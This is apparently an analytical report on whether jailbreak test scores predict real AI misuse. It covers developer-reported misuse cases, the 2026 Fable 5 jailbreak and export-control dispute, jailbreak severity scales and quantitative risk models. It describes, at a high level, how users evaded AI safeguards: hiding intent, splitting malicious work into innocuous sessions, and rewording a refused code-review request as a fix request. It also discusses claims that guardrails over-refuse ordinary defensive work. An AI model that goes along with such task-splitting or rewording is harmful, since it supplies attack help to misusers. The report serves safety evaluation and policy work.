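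According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. Yet GAO got a plan that it considered viable from the same conversation. Those three responses may have contained everything dangerous, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been lenient. The plan may also have consisted largely of pieces that were each acceptable, and a judge who scores one answer at a time would miss that kind of help.

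### Misuse by people with existing skills

Unlike novices, experts know which questions to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer. They can also phrase requests as ordinary professional work, so they may not need a jailbreak. Because they are already more likely to succeed without AI, it is less likely to enable something they couldn't otherwise do, but it can save them time or let a small team attempt more. Neither of the two studies measured how much AI helps experts, since the laboratory trial had no experts and the experts in the computer study worked without AI.

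The available evidence on experts comes mostly from developers' records of people they caught. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the conventional weapons cases, the users were writing software for hardware they already had and understood. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what went wrong. Claude gave the group real help, but Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

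Anthropic's five biological cases involved working scientists, and the company doesn't claim that they intended harm. In the first case, a classifier blocked Claude from helping with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a reseller platform serving dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform also began using other companies' more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

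This is an example of the baseline problem. When Claude refused, those users lost only the advantage it had over the next best model that would answer. A test of Claude alone would have correctly recorded a successful block, but the block may have done little to slow the research.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quote Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of state-linked researchers evading its controls. They report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons or will within two to three years. Those surveyed saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled people and states. The survey and the cases emphasise different people, but they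 don't contradict each other, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and a novice whose requests a classifier blocked would be unlikely to be among them.

### Cyberattacks by novices and experts

In cyberattacks, a model can carry out much of the harmful act itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in September 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the group got Claude to try to break into about 30 targets and that some of the attempts succeeded. In a later case from Anthropic, a criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

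The state-sponsored group was presumably expert to begin with, so it gained mostly speed and labour. Anthropic argues that less-skilled attackers now gain even more. In its 2026 report, the company states that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", citing an individual activist and unconnected criminals who ran campaigns that until recently would have taken many specialists.

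Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. If dangerous use had required skill, the correlation should have been much stronger.

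The score doesn't measure uplift, though, because it combines the user's intent, the model's ability to help and the actual or possible damage without estimating what the person would have done without AI. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts, so an expert who delegates everything in very simple prompts may be graded as less skilled. The researchers also picked accounts for which they had enough detail, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Their data are good evidence that people of varied ability use Claude for serious attacks, but weaker evidence that novices can now do what only experts could do before. A controlled trial would be a better test of that.

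### Why known cases can't check a test score

Real misuse is a poor way to check whether jailbreak scores were right. A documented attack is weak evidence that a model with a poor score was dangerous, and the absence of attacks is weak evidence that the tests exaggerate the risk.

Developers publish the misuse cases they detected and considered worth reporting. They don't know how many people misused a model without being noticed, and outsiders don't know how many attempts the safeguards stopped. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how often real misuse attempts succeed and compare that with a tester's success rate. A company that improves its detection may report more misuse even if its model has become safer.

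Many of the cases didn't involve the kind of jailbreak that testers use. One Iranian user asked Claude for help with malicious software, and Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, a fairly good result by the standards of a refusal test. But Anthropic reports that its safeguards performed less consistently when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking jobs, and the user went on to build surveillance tools. The refusal rate was accurate, but it didn't cover those smaller requests, which contributed to the misuse.

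The models may differ as well. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of someone illicitly copying a model's abilities. This may be because the safeguards were strong, because Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, or because the most careful users went undetected.

Even a confirmed attack may be weak evidence of uplift. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that authorities believe gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. People carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed, so these cases show misuse but don't show that the attacks depended on AI.

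For the rarest and worst attacks, the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Suppose ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and AI raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The chance of a year with no successful attack is

0.99^10 ≈ 90% without AI and 0.95^10 ≈ 60% with it.

A year with no successful attack is the most likely outcome whether or not AI has made each attempt five times as likely to succeed. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would, after one such year, still put about a 40% chance on AI having had that effect. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide much more data, but attackers rarely reveal which tools they used, and investigators usually can't rerun an attack without AI to see what would have happened.

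## The Fable 5 dispute and scales for rating a jailbreak's severity

Governments and developers have to respond to a jailbreak before anyone knows whether it helps people cause harm. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed so sharply about one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that the model was unavailable for nearly three weeks. They had no agreed way to rate the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed severity scales.

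### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners who defend software. At worst, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic rates above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

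Within three days, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) records in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"* that a script he had querying Fable 5 about once a minute lost access at 9:59 that evening.

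Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington for talks. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick citing an evaluation of the models' "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

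### The two sides' accounts

CNAS writes that the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a fuller version, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, and Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

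In its 12 June statement, which Willison quotes, Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed the report. It wrote that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws.

The two descriptions are compatible, because a credible partner can report a narrow jailbreak. The conflict is over what the jailbreak unlocked. Officials also had a complaint unrelated to severity. Willison cites an Axios story in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the solution might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". The suspension is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous officials thought the jailbreak was.

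Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls a jailbreak "minor" if it only gets answers to requests inside this margin, while "narrow harmful" and "universal" jailbreaks unlock dangerous behaviour. Anthropic rates every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

A stricter model can lead to more jailbreak reports. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so researchers could "unblock" many more harmless requests.

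### What the Amazon researchers did

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, read the research paper after Anthropic sent it to her. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work. Moussouris argues that this is not a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

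Anthropic's description sounds slightly more serious. Anthropic says that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Both accounts probably refer to the same output. A script that tests whether a vulnerability has been fixed often does so by trying to exploit it, so it also demonstrates the attack on unpatched software.

The model refused a request and then gave much of the same help when the request was reworded. By the usual definition this was a jailbreak, though possibly a harmless one. In effect, Moussouris objects that the model should not have refused the original request.

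Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor may conflict with its own rules. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what the model's classifiers are meant to block. The list rates finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and Anthropic expects to allow much of it. Exploit development is rated high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it whether or not other models can do it. The one demonstration was a short script that confirms a repair. If it counts as exploit development, it went beyond the safety margin, but the category may not be meant to cover such scripts. Settling this would require seeing the script, which isn't public.

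### What the comparison with weaker models shows

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift. Attackers could already get them elsewhere, and Anthropic's June statement said the other models found the flaws without any bypass. Kimi matters most in this comparison because neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch it off.

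The comparison is much weaker evidence about the technique. A task that all eight models can do is too easy to separate a strong model from a weak one. When Brown and colleagues built their test of uplift, they threw out every question that a weak model could answer, a filter that would have excluded Amazon's material. Some of the flaws were also public knowledge, so the models' training data may have included them.

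A better experiment would apply the same technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 found those too, the administration's description would be close to the truth. Anthropic writes that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it doesn't describe a test on harder code, and the statement would be true of Amazon's results even if nobody had run one.

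Anthropic also doesn't report how many tries or how much help each model got. If Haiku 4.5 needed 50 attempts and a hint about where to look, and Fable 5 needed one attempt and no hint, the jailbreak would still save an attacker some time, though probably not much with flaws this simple.

CNAS and Fox Business both mention companies besides Amazon, so there may have been other findings, but Anthropic compared models only on Amazon's report. In June, Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak, so the other companies may have used the same technique. If they found something different, their evidence isn't public.

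The best argument for the administration is that a first report sets only a lower bound on what a technique can do. Three days after release, officials could not know how much more this one could do, and the model behind the safeguards was exceptionally good at hacking. They could reverse a suspension but not a major cyberattack. However, CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the government left OpenAI's Daybreak unrestricted, although it has similar abilities to find and repair flaws. Fable 5's system card had also disclosed that the UK institute jailbroke the model within hours, so it should not have been a surprise that skilled researchers could get past the safeguards.

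### Who checked the evidence

Several outside parties supported Anthropic, but they examined different things.

| Who | What they examined | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Administration officials | Findings from Amazon and, by their account, five other companies | The workaround opened the full cyber abilities |
| Anthropic | Amazon's report, and other models on the same tasks | A minor jailbreak with no unique capability |
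| Moussouris | Amazon's report | Ordinary defensive work and no bypass |
| CAISI | Fable 5's old and new safeguards | "Extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic |
| Dozens of security experts who signed an open letter | Mainly their own experience with such models | No unique hacking ability |

Moussouris is a credible reader of the paper. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she describes reading the paper, not repeating its experiments. She also writes that her colleagues who signed the open letter had not yet read the paper. Their view that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws is an informed general opinion, and it adds little evidence about this jailbreak.

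CAISI's view would carry the most weight, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But the public statement of that view comes from Anthropic, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which can be strong and still have one serious vulnerability.

On the outputs in Amazon's report, the evidence favours Anthropic fairly clearly. How much more the technique could have produced remains open.

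### Pliny's claim

A jailbreaker known as Pliny, who often announces jailbreaks of new models online, also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. CyberScoop reported that the administration was alarmed by reports from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it didn't name and who may have been Pliny. In its 30 June post, Anthropic didn't name Pliny but responded generally that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor and that nobody had discovered a universal one.

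Claims like this are hard to assess from posted answers alone, because an alarming answer may give no uplift. Anthropic also passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an answer in a Fable 5 conversation may have come from Opus 4.8 after the classifiers worked as intended. Anthropic notifies users when this happens, but a screenshot might leave the notice out.

A useful check would establish which model wrote the answer, compare that answer with other models' answers, and try the technique on several harder requests. Anthropic's blanket classification doesn't include the results of such a check for each claim, so even if it is correct, it is the company's judgement of its own product.

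### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers "the specific technique", so it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a variant.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" and argued that making a model worse at finding bugs doesn't make the bugs disappear.

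If the original jailbreak gave attackers nothing, the repair made legitimate work harder and protected almost nobody. A severity rating can therefore justify leaving a harmless jailbreak alone, as well as prompt a developer to fix a dangerous one quickly. Senator Mark Warner, who criticised the directive, asked for restrictions to follow "clear rules and consistent standards", which would be difficult without some agreed measure of severity.

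### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, after the suspension. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
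| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker who has the technique needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
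| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The rater starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total to a level. Raters may use their judgement to raise that level, but not to lower it. Reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself, a weakness that the developer can't fix soon, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes both worse.

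The scale covers more of the steps between a bypassed refusal and harm than an attack success rate does. It rates capability gain lower if only some of the model's outputs work and it takes an expert to pick them out, a problem most jailbreak tests ignore. Anthropic counts knowledge of hacking under capability gain and knowledge of how to prompt a model under ease of weaponization.

### The Log4Shell example

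Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. Suppose a jailbroken model finds this flaw. In December 2021, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

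Some invented scores show how the arithmetic might go, assuming that all four axes run from 0 to 4 as capability gain does.

| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | Not scored |
| Result | 7 out of 16 | CJS-0 |

Breadth is zero in the 2021 column because Anthropic gives no points to a technique that works on only one vulnerability. A jailbreak that exposed one of the worst software flaws on record would then get less than half the available points. However, Anthropic's scale allows a rating to be raised, and it lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

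The example also shows that a severity rating needs a date. Security companies released Log4Shell scanners within days of the flaw becoming public, while a great many systems were still unpatched. Once those scanners were available, the jailbreak would have added far less capability, even though Log4Shell itself was at its most dangerous. A lower rating would then be correct as a measure of what the jailbreak adds, but it would badly mislead anyone who read it as a measure of the flaw's danger.

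### The other two proposals

The Center for a New American Security proposed its own four axes for rating a jailbreak's severity on 26 June, before Anthropic published its draft. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum followed in November with a rating system in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's system grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy.

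| What is rated | Anthropic | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gains |
| Range of requests or tasks | Breadth | Universality | Scope |
| Effort needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| Who can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion | – |
| Length of task it survives | – | Depth | – |

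The proposals largely agree on what matters, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all belong to the Forum, and Anthropic was already drafting its scale with the other three.

The clearest difference is CNAS's depth axis, which separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. The axis is useful for cyberattacks because an agent can do much of the work. Anthropic's scale would capture depth only indirectly, for instance as a larger capability gain. CNAS also counts universality across fields, such as cyber and biology, whereas CJS breadth covers only cyber tasks. CNAS's axes can structure a discussion, but they can't by themselves rank two jailbreaks because CNAS gives no points or formula.

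Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision tree that leads to an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Security teams have come to use all three because a flaw's severity, the likelihood of an attack and the right response are different questions. CJS combines severity and likelihood in one number, which Anthropic intends to use to decide its response. Publishing the four axis scores beside the level, as CVSS users commonly do with their component scores, would let readers separate severity from likelihood.

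### Whether adding the axes makes sense

Risk usually multiplies. A jailbreak that doubles what an attacker can do and is available to ten times as many attackers is about 20 times as dangerous, not 12 times. A plain sum of scores therefore looks wrong. But if each score is a logarithm of the underlying quantity, adding is correct, because

log(gain × breadth × users) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(users).

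Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests this reasoning. The reasoning is also a good justification for the zero rule. If the gain is zero, the product is zero whatever the other terms are, and adding ordinary scores can't reproduce that. A breadth score of zero is different because it means one vulnerability rather than none.

Earlier scales lack the rule. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, gives 40% of the score to how many companies' models a jailbreak affects, 30% to how many subjects it covers and 30% to how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak with full marks on the first two and none for danger would score 7 out of 10. 0DIN's minimum standard for bounty submissions should exclude the least dangerous cases, but the formula itself allows a high score for harmless output if the jailbreak works across enough models and subjects.

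Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the technique. This mostly avoids counting the same thing twice under ease and discoverability, even though simple techniques tend to spread quickly. Discoverability then corresponds to the chance that someone obtains the technique, and ease of weaponization to the chance that they can use it once they have it, so it is correct to multiply them.

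Adding the scores also assumes that a step on one axis is worth as much as a step on another. Suppose one step of capability gain makes a jailbreak ten times as dangerous, and one step of discoverability makes it three times as dangerous. Three extra steps of capability gain would then multiply the danger by 1,000 and three of discoverability would multiply it by 27, but both would add three points to the total. Anthropic offers no data to show that its steps are equal, and such data would be hard to collect.

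The zero rule also means that a one-point difference in capability gain can change the rating sharply. The technique in Amazon's report is now public in outline, so it might score 4 for discoverability. If it also scored 2 each for breadth and ease, a capability gain of 0 would make it CJS-0, while a gain of 1 would give it 9 points out of 16 and put it somewhere in the middle of the scale. The rating would then depend on whether the raters think the uplift is slight or nil, a question that Anthropic's comparison with weaker models only partly answered.

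### Who scores, and whether scorers would agree

Small disagreements between raters can easily change a jailbreak's severity level. Suppose two people rate the same jailbreak, and on each axis each of them gives the right score half the time, one point too many a quarter of the time and one point too few a quarter of the time. If a level covers four points, they will assign different levels about 39% of the time. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below, so the disagreement is substantial even though neither rater is ever more than a point off on any axis.

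The Fable 5 dispute suggests that real disagreements can be much larger. Moussouris and Anthropic would presumably have scored the capability gain at 0, while an official who believed the technique opened the model's full cyber abilities would have scored it at 4. A shared scale would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. But using one might have helped them see sooner which fact they disagreed about, and therefore which experiment to run.

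Developers currently rate jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies also set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. Anthropic's scale at least has a public rubric, so outsiders can check a rating against it. The rule that judgement can only raise a rating prevents a developer from lowering the total after the axes are scored. But a developer that wanted a low rating could still score the capability gain at zero, which would make the floor zero too.

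CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, and then rate it. Testing variants would address the main gap in the Fable 5 evidence, because it would show what a technique can do beyond the examples in the first report. But government raters have incentives too. Officials who have just restricted a model would find it awkward to rate the jailbreak as informational, and Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" had driven the decision. If a developer and an outside body scored each jailbreak separately and both scores were published, readers could at least see how often the two disagree.

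Raters may have to work quickly. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. In such a case, raters could answer most of the scale's questions by looking at the attack itself.

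### Whether a moving baseline lets risk creep upward

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available on the day of the rating. This is sensible for deciding what to do about a single jailbreak, because blocking an output that attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. Anthropic also argues that if many models can find a flaw, it is better to let Fable 5 find and repair it too.

However, the same rule can hide a large increase in danger over a series of models. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of carrying out some attack with today's tools, and each of the next six models, once jailbroken, raises that chance by two percentage points over the best tool available before it. Raters would score each jailbreak as a small gain, but after the sixth, the novice's chance would be 17%, more than three times what it was.

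This can happen only if the earlier gains remain available. If developers fix each jailbreak and nobody offers the same ability in another form, the baseline doesn't change. But developers also raise the baseline deliberately, by releasing models that do more without any jailbreak. Of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, five were Anthropic's own. A jailbreak of a company's newest model can therefore count as harmless because the company's earlier models already provide the same help. Competitors' models can have the same effect, since each company can correctly point out that its rivals already provide that help.

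The experts made a version of this argument in their open letter. According to CyberScoop, they objected that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. This is a good reason not to single out Fable 5, but it also means that the baseline is worrying.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, would reveal the creep. But it would be a poor guide to individual jailbreaks, because as models improved, almost every bypass would eventually count as critical, even if it added nothing to what other models already offered. Raters could report a jailbreak's gain over both current tools and the fixed baseline. A security team needs the first figure to decide which jailbreak to fix first, and a government needs the second to tell whether attacks are getting easier.

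## How to weigh the results in risk assessment and law

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time. To decide whether to release or restrict a model, developers and governments need an estimate of the harm from everyone who might misuse it, and a jailbreak result supplies only part of that estimate.

### From a bypass rate to an estimate of harm

Suppose attackers have to get past a safeguard before a model will help them. The harm that the model adds in a year is then roughly

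risk = A × b × u × g × H.

Here A is the number of people who attempt some kind of attack, and b is the chance that each of them persists until they get past the safeguard. u is the chance that the model's answers are then usable, and g is how much usable answers raise the person's chance of success. H is the average damage from a successful attack. The earlier formula for uplift combined b, u and g into the single term *p*₁ − *p*₀.

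The figures below are invented, but they show how a model that is easy to jailbreak can be the less dangerous one.

| | Weak model, easily jailbroken | Strong model, well defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year (A) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguard (b) | 90% | 5% |
| Chance that the answers are usable (u) | 50% | 90% |
| Added chance of success (g) | 0.01 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
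| Damage per success (H) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Added harm per year | $4.5 million | $90 million |

Attackers get past the weak model's safeguard 18 times as often as the strong model's, but the strong model adds 20 times as much harm because its answers are much more useful. The strong model's developer would have to cut its bypass rate from 5% to 0.25% to bring its risk down to the weak model's.

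Risk researchers use similar calculations. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of the attack succeeds, and the damage. Experts give a low, a best and a high estimate for each quantity, and a computer draws many combinations to produce a range of possible harm. As a check, the team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one expert, and planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

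Their method uses capability benchmarks to estimate how much AI adds to the risk, because red-teaming and uplift studies cost more and go out of date with each new model. It doesn't yet use jailbreak scores. In the tentative results of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), AI raised the estimated risk in seven of nine cyberattack scenarios, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase. A working jailbreak could therefore increase A and H in the formula above as well as g.

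Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm from AI by an exposure figure, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API. The figure is lower for restricted access and can be higher for open weights, partly because users can remove the safeguards. An analyst combining this figure with a separate bypass rate would have to avoid counting the loss of safeguards twice.

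### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 attackers each have a 50% chance of getting past the strong model's safeguard, and the other 900 have no chance. The average is still 5%. If the model's answers would help those same 100 people by 20 percentage points each and nobody else, the average gain is still two points, but the model now adds nine successful attacks a year instead of 0.9. If the answers would help only 100 of the other 900, the model adds none.

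Experts may be good at beating safeguards but have little need of the model, which would make the true risk lower than the product. Or a few unusually determined people may both persist longest and make the best use of the answers, which would make it higher. A jailbreak test run by professionals can't show which of these is true, because it doesn't measure how attackers differ.

Attackers also share techniques. A bypass rate of 5% could mean that each attacker has a separate 5% chance, or that each year there is a 5% chance of someone publishing a jailbreak that all of them can use. The average harm is the same in both cases, but in the second the model adds no attacks in 19 years out of 20 and about 18 in the other year. A few quiet years would then be weak evidence of safety, and a government would need to prepare for the bad year rather than the average one. A published jailbreak might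 also tempt more people to attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people.

The damage term causes a different problem, because a few extreme events can dominate the average. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks each do $1 million of damage and the other does $100 billion. The average is about $1 billion. An analyst with records of 50 attacks has a 61% chance of seeing no extreme ones, in which case they would estimate $1 million, about a thousandth of the true average. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total risk when damage is distributed this way, and they recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

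Even without these problems, errors multiply. If an analyst knows each of the five numbers to within a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If all five numbers are off by a factor of three in the direction that pushes the product the same way, the product is off by a factor of 243.

The available data are often poor. Anterola and colleagues start their cyber model from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central figure. The researchers chose the model's other inputs themselves, for illustration. For biological weapons, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

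A product of this kind is therefore more useful for identifying which number matters most than for its total. In the table, improving the weak model's safeguard could save at most $4.5 million a year. A tester with a limited budget would do better to find out whether the strong model's 5% is really 2% or 10%, since each percentage point is worth $18 million.

### How a safety case uses red-team results

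UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, and list the safeguards it plans to use. The developer then gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether the evidence and retesting plan are sufficient. Outside parties can collect evidence, for example by attacking the system, or review the developer's own. The institute also recommends showing these parties the final justification and publishing a version without sensitive details.

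These steps don't specify how much resistance is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work that out. In it, a hypothetical developer tries to show that a model adds less than a set amount of expected harm by helping novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Three of the paper's six researchers were at the UK institute.

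Specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each red-teamer spends and how many requests they complete, and scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The results form a curve showing how much help red-teamers get for a given amount of effort, which is much more informative than a single success rate.

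When a red-teamer does something that would get an account banned, the developer tells them but leaves the account open so the test can continue. It then adds to their total the time a banned user would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. The estimate can therefore include account bans, a safeguard that most outside jailbreak tests leave out.

The next step converts effort into risk. If *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a success, the expected harm is

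R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The developer needs three versions of p(t): without the model, with an unguarded model, and with the safeguarded one. It gets the third by shifting the second. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

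p_safeguarded( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unguarded( r/Q ).

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but more slowly. The model's uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R without any model.

An invented example shows how this affects a jailbreak score. Suppose 100 novices a year attempt an attack that requires 60 answers from a model. Each can use two answers a day, so the work takes 30 days with an unguarded model. Getting past safeguards adds a day per answer, which brings the total to 90 days. Without the model, the same work would take 120 days. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success.

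| | Days needed | Novices willing to spend that long | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 120 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Unguarded model | 30 | 50% | 5.0 |

The unguarded model adds 4.4 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.4, so the safeguards remove about 91% of the uplift. Yet red-teamers with enough time would get every request answered, and a tester who counted only answered requests would report an attack success rate of 100%. That rate would be the same if each answer took an extra day and a half, even though the attacker would then need 120 days and the model would add nothing.

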